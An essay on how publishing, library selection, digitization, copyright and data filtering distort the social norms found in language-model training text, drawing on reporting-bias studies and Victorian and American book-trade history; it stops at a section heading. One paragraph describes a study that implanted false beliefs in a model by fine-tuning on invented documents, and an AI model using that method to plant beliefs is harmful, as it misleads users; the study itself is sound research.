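# How the economics of publishing skews the social norms in AI training text

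## Social norms, training text and the steps between them

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text. What people write, publish, keep and scan often depends on commercial or legal reasons. Publishers issue what they expect to sell, and copyright keeps most readers and researchers from accessing a scanned book for decades. The collections are therefore not a random sample of what a population thinks, says or does. Scholars of computing, book history and public opinion have studied how much this matters for social norms, the informal rules about how to behave, and whether models trained on such text learn an inaccurate picture of those rules.

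### What people do, what they approve of, and what they think others approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what people in a group commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. In the paper's example, Americans widely disapprove of littering, but many of them litter.

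The three psychologists tested the distinction in a hospital parking garage. They littered the floor with handbills, cigarette butts and paper cups on some occasions and cleared it on others. They then tucked a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. In the littered garage, 41% dropped it on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when visitors had just seen an accomplice drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. Visitors to the littered and clean garages presumably had similar opinions of littering, but they saw different evidence of what other people did and acted on it.

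A visitor can also disapprove of littering but think that everyone else in the garage wouldn't mind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls the visitor's own view a "personal normative belief" and the guess about others' views a "normative expectation", and notes that often only the guess affects behavior. Such guesses can be badly wrong. In a 1972 study that the encyclopedia describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Social scientists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance.

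Researchers have to measure each of these differently. They can learn how common littering is by watching garages. To learn what people approve of, they have to ask. When the Pew Research Center surveyed US adults about behavior in public, 59% said that playing music out loud is rarely or never acceptable, but that figure doesn't measure how many people do it. To learn what people believe about others' approval, researchers have to ask them to guess the survey's result.

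Text mixes all three. In a novel, a passenger throws a newspaper from a train window, the narrator is disgusted, and the passenger glances round to see who minded. A reader could take the scene as evidence of what passengers did, of what the author's circle approved of, or of what passengers feared others would think. It may be poor evidence of what passengers did, because writers tend to mention the unusual and leave out the ordinary, which researchers call reporting bias. So a claim that books misstate "the norm" on littering is incomplete unless it specifies which of the three norms is meant.

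### Training corpora and the stages of training

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Developers measure its size in tokens, the units that software splits text into before a model processes it. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

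The makers of the leading commercial models publish little about their corpora, so much of what outsiders know comes from open projects. One of the best documented is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the first stage of training. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 231,000 tokens per volume in the books that Google scanned at Harvard's libraries, so the Olmo corpus is as long as some 26 million such volumes.

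That first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's "weights", the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce the error. The error is averaged over all the tokens, so a kind of writing that supplies a tenth of the tokens supplies a tenth of the terms in that average. This is why the proportions of a corpus matter. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the same manner, whether the opening reads like a sermon or a forum quarrel.

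Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Post-training refers to the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, and it usually includes fine-tuning on sample answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another part, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that human raters prefer, or that a program can verify as correct, and penalizes others. Many developers now add a phase called "midtraining" between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as typically more specialized than pretraining, with more code, mathematics and text written as instructions, and longer than fine-tuning.

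The stages differ greatly in size. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Post-training can still affect norms considerably, because developers choose its text and rewards to change how the model answers people. A norm that the pretraining text suggests may or may not survive post-training.

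### Collections that recur in the research

Six sources of text come up repeatedly in this literature, some as training data and some as evidence about the history of print.

- Google Books is a scanning project, begun in the 2000s, that by Google's own count has made more than 40 million books searchable, in over 400 languages.
- HathiTrust describes itself as a not-for-profit collaborative of academic and research libraries, founded in 2008; its shared digital library holds roughly 19 million items, according to NISO (2026), the US standards body for libraries and publishers.
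- Project Gutenberg is a free online library whose volunteers prepare e-books, mostly of works in the public domain, meaning works that copyright does not protect and anyone may copy.
- BookCorpus is a set of 7,185 self-published novels that Google used in training BERT, an influential early language model.
- Books3 is a much larger set of e-books, mostly under copyright, that seems to come from a file-sharing download.
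- Common Crawl is an archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name gathers with an automated crawler.

The descriptions of BookCorpus and Books3 come from *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), a study of how developers select text.

### A novel and a letter

About six stages of selection determine whether a person's opinion ends up in the text a model is trained on. Two imaginary documents illustrate these stages. In 1894, a Boston author writes a novel about a woman who breaks off her engagement. In the same month, a shop clerk in nearby Worcester writes to her sister about breaking off her own engagement.

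A story about a broken engagement can become training text only if someone writes it down. A novelist does so partly for money, and shapes the story so that strangers will want to read it. A clerk writes it in a letter to her sister because her sister has moved away. If they still shared a house, she would have told the story aloud and left no text, as most people did with most of what they thought about engagements.

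Then a publisher or platform issues it. A Boston firm judges that enough people will pay for the novel and prints a thousand copies. Nobody issues the letter, which exists in one copy. Getting published is far easier now than in 1894, because a website will usually post a stranger's account of a broken engagement at once and for free. The web has therefore made public a lot of writing that no publisher would have paid for.

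Libraries largely determine which texts survive. A university library buys a novel, binds and catalogs it, and keeps it for a century, but a private letter stays in a drawer until someone clears the house, and survives only if a descendant offers the family papers to an archive.

Next, someone digitizes the text. Google began scanning Harvard's library holdings in 2006, and Cargnelutti and colleagues retrieved the scans by barcode, one for each of 1,075,899 listed volumes. A project organized this way includes the novel but misses a loose letter in an archive box, because the letter is not a volume. Letters are included once somebody has collected them in a book. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, used diaries and letters among its 187 historical texts, and the search for those texts began in the Harvard scans. But an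 editor had usually judged such letters worth printing, and few editors thought that of a shop clerk's letters.

After that, the law or a licence has to permit the use. The Harvard team released 983,004 of the volumes, about 91%, using HathiTrust's copyright database to identify works in the public domain. The 1894 novel qualifies. If the author had published it in 1954, it would be less likely to qualify. A Google engineering manager estimated in 2010, as Computerworld reported, that about 20% of the world's books were in the public domain and that the vast majority were still in copyright but out of print, so nobody was selling them or could freely copy them. Access to out-of-copyright books can also depend on a contract. Penn Libraries had access to about 800,000 HathiTrust volumes for computational analysis until it signed a distribution agreement with Google, which raised the number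 to 6.6 million. The letter may also have been out of copyright for a long time, but nobody can use it as training text until it is scanned.

Finally, a developer filters and weights the remaining text, and this stage removes the most. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, non-English text and malformed pages left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of "quality", and repeated the best-graded text up to seven times. To set the share of each topic, they trained many small models on different mixtures and chose the mixture they predicted would give the best scores on a set of test tasks. They did not aim to match the views of any population. The chosen mixture was much heavier in science, mathematics and software than the web itself.

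Here, "quality" means resemblance to examples that a developer has picked. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model, scored web pages by their likeness to books, Wikipedia and popular online articles. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five percentage points, while each doubling in length raised it by about nine. A short private letter full of "I" and "you" would probably score low for both reasons, although the study tested school journalism rather than letters. The Olmo 3 team used other examples, chiefly answers to questions and conversations with chatbots, and an 1894 novel resembles those little more than the letter does.

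The same team applied a privacy rule to the academic PDFs in its corpus. When a document linked personal details to a named individual, the team kept it only if documents of that type are "intended for public dissemination". The rule keeps a research paper that lists its authors' employers but removes a bank statement. Such a rule is meant to remove documents like a scan of the clerk's letter, which gives her sister's name, address and illness, and there are good reasons for removing them.

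The letter is almost certainly missing from any training corpus. The novel may be missing too, even though it passed easily through the library. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix and academic PDFs another 13.6%. Most of the rest is code and mathematics, and the mix includes no separate set of commercially published books, so the novel would reach that model only if a web page carried it.

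### Two hypotheses

The claim that publishing skews what models learn about norms has a weak version and a strong version. The weak version is that training corpora over-represent some genres, eras and authors. The strong version is that models therefore encode or output the wrong norms.

Considerable evidence already supports the weak form. About nine in ten of the Harvard volumes that Cargnelutti and colleagues could date are dated between 1820 and 1920. Gururangan and colleagues reviewed earlier research on who writes Wikipedia, books and news, and concluded that people in relatively powerful social positions produce a disproportionate share of this text. Still, "over-represent" needs a standard of comparison. A collection that fairly samples what American publishers issued in 1894 may be a very poor sample of what American shop clerks believed. A skew in one collection also does not necessarily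 carry over to a given model, as the Olmo 3 mix shows.

The strong form does not follow from the weak one. If novelists and clerks felt the same way about broken engagements, a corpus with too many novels would still give the right answer on that subject. A model may also learn which attitudes belong to which kinds of writing, and so reproduce a novelist's view when continuing a novel without presenting it as the public's view. Post-training may then override what the model learned from the corpus. Holding a skewed norm is also a different failure from reporting one. A model that advises a user to keep an unwanted engagement acts on the norm, whereas one that misjudges how many Americans would approve of breaking it off gets a fact wrong.

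Errors can also arise even when a corpus has the right proportions. Underwood and colleagues regard the written record as a biased sample of past behavior, but they add that compressing documents into a model may flatten the differences between those documents, and that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. Counting the books in a corpus cannot show whether either problem has occurred. The most direct evidence comes from training otherwise identical models on different selections of text and comparing their answers. Researchers can also ask a released model survey questions and compare its answers with those of the population concerned. This can reveal an error, but not whether the books, the filters or the post-training caused it.

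## How a skewed selection of text misstates a norm

Survey researchers can misjudge a population because they question the wrong mix of people, or because the people they question give answers that differ from what they think or do. The resulting error can be calculated the same way when a corpus replaces the respondents.

### Selection error and measurement error

Suppose researchers want to know what fraction of a population approves of breaking off an unhappy engagement, and they divide the population into groups. Group g makes up a share p_g of the population, and a fraction h_g of its members approve. The population's approval rate is the sum of p_g × h_g over all groups, or Σp_g h_g.

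The researchers then estimate that rate from a corpus. Group g wrote a share q_g of the passages about engagements, and a fraction t_g of its passages express approval, so the corpus rate is Σq_g t_g. Adding and subtracting Σq_g h_g splits the difference between the two rates into two sums:

corpus rate − population rate = Σ(q_g − p_g)h_g + Σq_g(t_g − h_g)

The first sum is the selection error, which comes from including groups in the wrong proportions. The second is the measurement error, which arises because a group's texts express something other than what its members hold. An invented example has two groups of equal size, one of which wrote nearly everything:

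| | Share of population (p) | Hold the norm (h) | Share of corpus (q) | Texts express it (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The population rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, and the corpus rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. The selection error is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.16, and the measurement error is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.19. Because these errors nearly cancel, the corpus looks nearly representative if only the totals are compared, although group A wrote 90% of it and both groups' texts understate their members' approval. Correcting only the groups' shares would make the estimate worse, lowering it to 0.45.

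With two groups, the selection error simplifies to (q_A − p_A)(h_A − h_B), which here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the groups agree, the error is zero no matter how lopsided the corpus is.

The split between selection and measurement error depends partly on convention. If researchers weight the measurement error by population shares instead of corpus shares, the same data give +0.12 for selection and −0.15 for measurement, with the same total of −0.03. If none of a group's writing reached the corpus, as with clerks whose letters were never published, nobody can observe that group's t_g.

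The value of h also depends on which norm the researchers mean, so the same passages can describe what people approve of fairly accurately but badly misstate what they do.

### Reporting bias

Measurement error would remain even if every group wrote its fair share, because people don't write down a random sample of what happens to them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrates this with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.

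These counts are rough, because "was late" also matches "it was late", and writers can describe a punctual person in other words. A comparison of crashes is more reliable, because the two researchers could check it against US transport statistics for 2006. Motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and airplanes about once every 80 million miles, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

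Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. First, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, following what the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They don't normally say "I paid for the book and then I owned it." Second, people talk about what interests them, which isn't always what is rare. They seldom mention a scratch on the left arm, though it may be less common than a pregnancy. The bias also varies by genre, since sports pages and celebrity magazines overrepresent different things.

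A skewed selection of text can greatly misstate a descriptive norm. A researcher who took the two punctuality phrases at face value would conclude that people are late 94% of the time. The same sentences are still decent evidence of what people expect, because lateness is worth mentioning only where punctuality is the rule. Apologies for lateness also give a fairly good idea of how people regard it. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions that imply a norm by mentioning an exception. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them.

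Novelists dwell on breaches of social norms because a plot needs trouble. An engagement that leads smoothly to a wedding gives them little to write about, so a Boston novelist writing in 1894 might have the heroine break it off. A researcher who counted engagements in novels would probably find far more broken ones than a parish register would show.

A story can show someone breaking a norm and still endorse the norm. In a novel about a broken engagement, for example, the heroine rehearses her excuses, her mother weeps, and the neighbors stop calling. Even readers who have never seen an engagement broken can learn from these reactions that her circle disapproves. Similarly, murder is far more common in crime novels than in ordinary towns, but most of these novels treat it as wrong.

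The same novelist could instead attack the rule by making the mother ridiculous and giving the heroine a happy life alone. That book would still be evidence that the rule was in force. To use such a novel as evidence, a researcher has to record what the character did, how other characters reacted and how the author presented the outcome, and each can give a different value of t.

### Titles, copies, readers and tokens

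Shares such as q_g also depend on what the researcher counts. In a hypothetical country, publishers issue 80 collections of sermons and 20 thrillers in a year. Each collection runs to 150,000 tokens and sells 500 copies, and each thriller runs to 100,000 tokens and sells 20,000 copies. Every sermon buyer buys one book, every thriller buyer buys five, and nobody buys both.

| Unit | Sermons | Thrillers | Sermons' share |
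|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Tokens, with each title counted once | 12 million | 2 million | 86% |
| Copies sold | 40,000 | 400,000 | 9% |
| Readers | 40,000 | 80,000 | 33% |

If a third of the country goes to church, sermons look heavily over-represented when we count titles, under-represented when we count copies sold, and about right when we count readers. A historian who wants to know what people read would count copies or readers. For a language model, the number of tokens matters most, because training averages the prediction error over tokens.

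A training corpus can also lose most of the information about popularity. Developers remove duplicate documents, so a thriller that sold a million copies may count no more than one that sold fifty. When developers repeat favored text, they select it with quality filters, which don't measure readership. Google Books has a similar limitation because libraries shelve bestsellers and failures alike, which is partly why critics have objected to using it as a record of culture.

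Reporting bias appears in counts of both phrases and claims, but the size of a particular distortion may depend on which is counted. Gordon and Van Durme counted raw phrases in web text, as well as claims that a program called Knext had extracted from news, Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, blogs and other sources. In the raw web text, "murdered" outnumbers "breathed" by almost four to one. Among the extracted claims, breathing outnumbers murder by more than two to one, partly because Knext discards any mention of murder that lacks a victim. The gap between lateness and punctuality is wider among the claims than in the raw text, with 31,168 claims of lateness and 14 of punctuality.

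### The argument from context

The error formula treats a corpus as one pool from which passages are drawn at random. But a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can learn that murder is common in thrillers and rare in parish newsletters. If it keeps the two genres separate, an excess of thrillers should do little harm to its answers about a parish. This is the main theoretical objection to the idea that a skewed corpus produces a skewed model.

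A simplified calculation shows that the mixture of the corpus matters most when the context gives no clue to who is writing. Suppose a model has learned the corpus in the first example perfectly and has to continue a passage about engagements. If the opening words give no clue to the writer's group, the best prediction weights the groups by their shares of the corpus, and the model expresses approval with probability 0.57. Now suppose the opening words are 20 times as likely to come from group B as from group A. Multiplying group B's share of 0.1 by 20 gives it a weight of 2, against 0.9 for group A, so the probability that B is writing rises from 10% to 69% and the probability of approval falls to 0.39. If the words are 200 times as likely to come from B, the probability of approval is 0.31, close to the rate in B's own texts.

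Context can identify a writer's group, but it can't recover the views that writers leave out. In the example, 40% of group B approve but only 30% of their texts express approval, so a model with a perfect cue to the group would still estimate 30%. To estimate the national rate, the model also needs the size of each group, which it can't get just by telling the groups apart. Text that reports survey results might supply it.

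The effect of skewed text also depends on the form of the request. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that when a model continues text, its probabilities match the frequencies of real events only if the text is unbiased. When it answers a question, its probabilities reflect which responses would be good ones. A model might write a story full of late guests and then correctly answer that most guests arrive on time.

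Experiments can partly answer how much context a model needs to identify the kind of text it is given. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences from 32 artificial grammars. Some models were trained with labels showing which grammar had produced each sequence, and others without. All were then tested on whether they could correctly continue unlabeled sequences. Given five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and the one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both succeeded about 82% of the time. So a model can identify the kind of text it is given, but one trained with labels needs a longer sample. Real genres overlap far more than these grammars do, and many questions to a chatbot are short.

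### Bananas, carrots and larger models

Color offers a test of whether language models reproduce reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google Books, presumably because people take yellow for granted. They asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colors, then had language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are …".

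The models, which included GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, had at most 1.5 billion weights. Their predictions matched the skewed text more closely than they matched human judgment. For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, picking the most frequent color in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time, while the best model was right 42.9% of the time. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material and size. They found that larger models did no better, but all the models they tested were also small.

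Much larger models gave a different result. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the color test on models of up to 540 billion weights. The largest, Google's PaLM, scored 64.9% across all the objects, compared with 36.3% for the book counts. On single-color objects, PaLM scored 80.8% and the largest GPT-3 82.3%. As PaLM grew from 8 billion weights to 540 billion, its correlation with human judgment rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

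These high scores came from prompts that included five solved examples. Without them, the same PaLM model got only 42.6% across all objects, not far above the score for the book counts. The examples didn't change the model's weights or its training text, so they must have worked as context, which fits the theoretical argument well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "most" may also have helped, if writers rarely use it with unusual colors. They acknowledge that Google Books is only a stand-in for the models' training text.

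All three color studies date from before 2025, and their largest models are now several generations old. The studies show that reporting bias in text need not produce an equal bias in a model, but they can't show how much bias remains in current models. Color is also an easy case because nearly everyone agrees on the color of carrots, whereas approval of a broken engagement varies between groups.

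*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested knowledge closer to social life by comparing the probabilities that five models gave to pairs of sentences. On average, the models gave a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher, 96% of the time. They gave a likely event a higher probability than an unlikely one only 78% of the time, while people scored 95% on the same comparison. Three of the five gave a higher probability to "The child scolded the principal" than to "The principal scolded the child". Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, since writers often record unlikely events but almost never record impossible ones. The probabilities also depended heavily on how common the individual words were, which weakens the test as a measure of belief.

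### Newer tests

Later work has not shown that scale solves the problem. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) examined 35 base models from ten families and found that their predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned images. People writing captions seldom count objects, describe positions or mention what is absent. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one web-scale collection conveyed a spatial relation. Open models scored on average 54 points below people on tests of such skills, and the gap did not close with more data, larger models or translated captions. Captions written under instructions to include the missing information did help.

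The difference from color may be how much the text leaves out. Books mention yellow bananas, though too rarely, and a large model can apparently make up for that. It has much less to work with when writers hardly mention something. Many social norms are probably more like the color of bananas, since advice columns, quarrels and apologies often state them. Rules so obvious that nobody argues about them may be more like the positions of objects in a photograph, which writers seldom describe.

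Other experiments test whether a model keeps what it learns from one kind of text separate from the rest. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though models recognized the documents as false when asked directly. The model did not adopt the belief when it was trained on chats in which it was told to pretend the claim was true.

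A novel falls somewhere between these cases. It is openly invented, like the documents with notices, and reading it also involves a kind of pretending. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished model on one claim at a time, whereas a norm in a pretraining corpus competes with a great deal of other text. Still, their result is evidence against assuming that a model's general beliefs will be unaffected by text that is clearly unreliable.

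Fiction can also affect how a model behaves outside fiction. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant fine-tuned on small sets of stories about people took on a helpful character's behavior in ordinary chat, but not a dismissive character's. If the same holds in pretraining, a likable heroine who breaks her engagement might influence an assistant more than several villains who break theirs. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) found a milder effect by comparing a BERT model trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and the novels in BookCorpus. The Wikipedia-only model was better overall at predicting words in Wikipedia articles, but the model also trained on novels was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could" in those articles.

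Some of a model's preferences also persist across contexts. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) asked models questions that have many valid answers, then asked them again in different forms. In a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, most of the favored answers that survived rewording were already present after pretraining. Further fine-tuning reduced these persistent biases by 4.5 percentage points and biases that disappeared with rewording by 10.3 points. Rewriting the prompt to remove biases had less effect, reducing the persistent ones by 1.6 points and the others by 5.8.

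## What the book trade pays to have written and published

How much of a corpus each group writes depends partly on who can afford to write and on what publishers, libraries and booksellers will pay for. Book historians and economists have reconstructed much of this for novels in Victorian Britain and for American books since 1960. They know much more about which authors got into print than about whether money changed what those authors wrote about right and wrong.

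### Mudie's Select Library

In 1842 Charles Edward Mudie, who kept a stationery shop in London, began lending books to his customers. At its peak his library had an estimated 50,000 subscribers and sent books across the British Empire. Wade (2025), in *Mudie's Select Library and the Shelf Life of the Nineteenth–Century Novel*, explains that the high price of new fiction made such a lender powerful. From the 1820s to the 1890s, publishers typically charged 31 shillings and sixpence for a new three-volume novel. A basic subscription to Mudie's cost 21 shillings a year. Few readers bought new novels, so the circulating libraries took most of a first printing at a bulk discount and controlled access to the book until a cheaper edition came out. Between 1858 and 1865, Mudie's bought 30% to 60% of the stock of Smith, Elder, a major publisher.

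A customer that large could ruin a book by not buying it. Mudie said openly that he selected books, and told a magazine in 1860 that his subscribers wanted "a barrier of some kind between themselves and the lower floods of literature". Novelists accused him of censorship. Many later critics accepted that he judged fiction by whether a young girl could safely hear it read aloud. If they were right, his guess about his customers' morals helped determine how Victorian novels treated adultery, religious doubt and broken engagements.

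Wade tested this belief with eight of the library's catalogues, dated from 1848 to 1907, which list 22,040 works of fiction. Wade took every novel from ten sample years in a bibliography of Victorian fiction and checked whether Mudie's ever listed it. The table gives the percentage listed for five of those years.

| Year of publication | One volume | Two volumes | Three volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
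| 1842 | 23% | 40% | 22% |
| 1852 | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| 1863 | 26% | 80% | 97% |
| 1874 | 28% | 80% | 95% |
| 1893 | 63% | 92% | 98% |

The low early figures may partly reflect lost records, since the first surviving catalogue dates from 1848. The bibliography is also incomplete for one-volume novels after 1880. The library was far choosier about short books, but it took at least nine in ten three-volume novels in every sample year from 1855 until the format collapsed in the 1890s, so it can't have rejected many of those for indecency.

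Mudie's library was most selective about religious novels. It listed only 7% of the sampled novels from the Religious Tract Society and 18% of those from the Society for Promoting Christian Knowledge, compared with 95% from Hurst and Blackett, its largest supplier. The two societies mostly published short, cheap stories with a moral or religious message. The low prestige of these stories would explain why Mudie's left most of them out, since a library that selected mainly for morality would have had little reason to refuse them.

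Money also worked against the supposed standard. When Mudie's was short of cash, it promoted sensation novels, stories of crime and scandal that worried reviewers, because they attracted subscribers. After the library overexpanded in the early 1860s, several publishers secretly rescued it, and for a time they strongly influenced what it ordered.

Some of the famous exclusions did happen. In 1859 Mudie's bought 300 copies of George Meredith's *The Ordeal of Richard Feverel*, then stopped advertising it after what Mudie called "several respectable families" complained. Wade suggests that such cases drew so much attention because they were rare. A book could also succeed without the library. Mudie's never listed *Knocknagow*, an 1879 novel by the Irish nationalist Charles Kickham, which a Dublin firm sold in one volume for three shillings and sixpence. Irish printers produced at least 100,000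 copies over the following century.

The catalogues can't show how much the library influenced fiction. They list titles but not numbers of copies, and they don't record what authors and publishers cut from manuscripts to avoid a refusal. If a library accepts 97% of the novels offered to it, it may have no standards, or authors and publishers may already be following the ones it has.

### How many novels, and how many by women

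The novels that scholars now read are a tiny part of what publishers issued. Riddell and Betancourt (2018) estimate in *Reassembling the English novel, 1789-1919* that between 40,000 and 63,000 new novels appeared in the British Isles over those years. The range is wide because nobody has listed every novel published after 1836. For later years, they combined counts of all new books with the number of novels reviewed in a London magazine and a specialist's estimates for three years in the 1880s and 1890s. They inferred what share of new books were novels from the years in which these records overlap.

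Output rose from an estimated 701 novels in the 1790s to between 5,580 and 8,365 in the 1890s. Between 1840 and 1855, the number of new novels per million people rose from 3.1 to 6.4 a year. *Common Library 1.0* (2019), which describes a sample of Victorian novels, attributes the century's growth to a larger population, new technology and new financial institutions. Because of this growth, a collection with a fixed number of novels from each decade would badly misrepresent what publishers issued, and one that included every novel would be weighted heavily towards the end of the period.

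Among novels whose author's gender is known, women wrote the majority at the start of the 19th century and roughly 40% by its end. Mudie's doesn't seem to have caused the decline. In the sample years up to 1874, the library listed 35% of women's one-volume novels and 34% of men's, and in 1874 it took 72 of the 73 longer novels that women published. Publishers selected against women later, when they decided which novels to keep selling. Riddell and Betancourt found that men wrote between 40% and 58% of the novels published from 1789 to 1919, but 71% of those still in print.

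The figures for American books of all kinds are very different. In *The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation*, Waldfogel (2023) inferred authors' gender from their first names. Authors with female names wrote 10% of the 19th-century books in the Library of Congress. Their share was 18% for books from 1960 and nearly 40% by 2010. A few years later, women accounted for more than half of new US copyright registrations for books.

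The gap between women's 10% share of American books and their roughly 40% share of British novels is partly due to country, but probably more to genre. Besides fiction, the Library of Congress holds books on law, theology, science and government, and men dominated most of those professions. Women's share of a corpus therefore depends on its mix of genres as well as its dates. A collection of Victorian novels may represent women's writing fairly well even though a general library from the same decades hardly does.

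Waldfogel's study bears on whether women published less because readers wanted fewer books by women. It uses Amazon sales of 8.9 million titles from 2018 to 2021 and about 200 million ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books. Within a genre, each additional percentage point in women's share of titles went with about one additional point in their share of sales. If publishers could tell in advance which books would sell, women's share of sales would have risen more slowly than their share of titles, because publishers would already have been publishing the best of the women's manuscripts, and any added later would be weaker and sell less. The pattern held in both growing and shrinking genres, so a boom in romance can't explain it. Waldfogel also did not find that the new books by women crowded out books by men.

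This suggests that the old imbalance had more to do with who was in a position to write and publish than with what readers would buy. Waldfogel proposes that writing became easier for women as more of them entered paid work and the other barriers to a career fell. But the sales figures cover purchases from 2018 to 2021, including purchases of older books, so they can't show what readers in 1960 would have bought.

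Whether the change also corrected an error in norms depends on how much women's and men's views differ on the subject. Having too few women's books could cause a large selection error for opinions on housework and almost none for opinions on littering.

### Race, class and income

In 2020 Richard Jean So, a literary scholar at McGill University, and the journalist Gus Wezerek published a count of novelists by race in the New York Times. Boing Boing's *Number crunching the overwhelming whiteness of the book publishing industry* (2020) quotes their description of the method. They started with English-language fiction released by some of the most prolific publishing houses between 1950 and 2018, and kept the titles that were held by at least ten libraries and that they could find in digital form. White authors wrote 95% of these books. The Nation reported a figure of 89% for 2018 alone, when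 non-Hispanic white people made up about 60% of the US population. The count excludes self-published fiction and small presses, where the proportions may differ.

Part of So's research suggests that editors influence who gets published. According to McGill News' *A deep dive into racial inequality in the literary world*, the number of writers of color at Random House rose significantly after the novelist Toni Morrison became an editor there in 1967 and dropped sharply when she left the role in 1983. One publisher is a small sample, but readers' tastes are unlikely to have changed so suddenly in the year she left.

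PEN America's *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) describes how a mostly white workforce could produce mostly white lists without anyone intending it. Nobody can measure in advance whether a manuscript is good or will sell, so editors rely on their own judgment of what is "marketable". They support that judgment with "comps", recent books that resemble the manuscript and whose sales suggest what it might earn. *Has the DEI Backlash Come for Publishing?*, a 2024 Atlantic essay by So and the literary scholar Dan Sinykin, cites a finding that white authors wrote more than 95% of the 500 comps used most often from 2013 to 2019. An agent with an unusual manuscript has few past successes to cite, and a book the publisher declines can't become a comp for the next one.

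The pattern can also change quickly. Sinykin and So found that between 2019 and 2023, nonwhite authors' share of new novels at four large publishers rose from 9% to 16%, and Black authors' share from 4% to 9%, as Publishers Lunch reported. An archive containing seventy years of older novels would change much more slowly, because four years of new ones would add little to it.

Researchers know less about authors' class than about their gender. They can guess an author's gender from the name on the title page, but publishers didn't print the father's occupation there. Riddell and Betancourt note that studies of British writers' social and educational backgrounds have often relied on fragmentary or biased samples.

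Charity records give some evidence of novelists' incomes. Wade found that of 110 authors with at least 30 novels each in the Mudie's catalogues, 35 had applied to the Royal Literary Fund, a charity for writers in need, or had surviving relatives who did. Emma Marshall, who began writing novels after her husband's business failed, had 108 listed and still needed help. Many authors sold a novel's copyright for about £50, so those without other income had to keep writing novels.

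These 110 people were fewer than 2% of the authors in the catalogues but wrote at least 15% of the titles. Low pay probably kept some people from writing and pushed others to write far more. In a corpus that gives every title the same weight, an overworked professional may count for a hundred times as much as someone who wrote a single novel.

### Romance, crime and the price of a book

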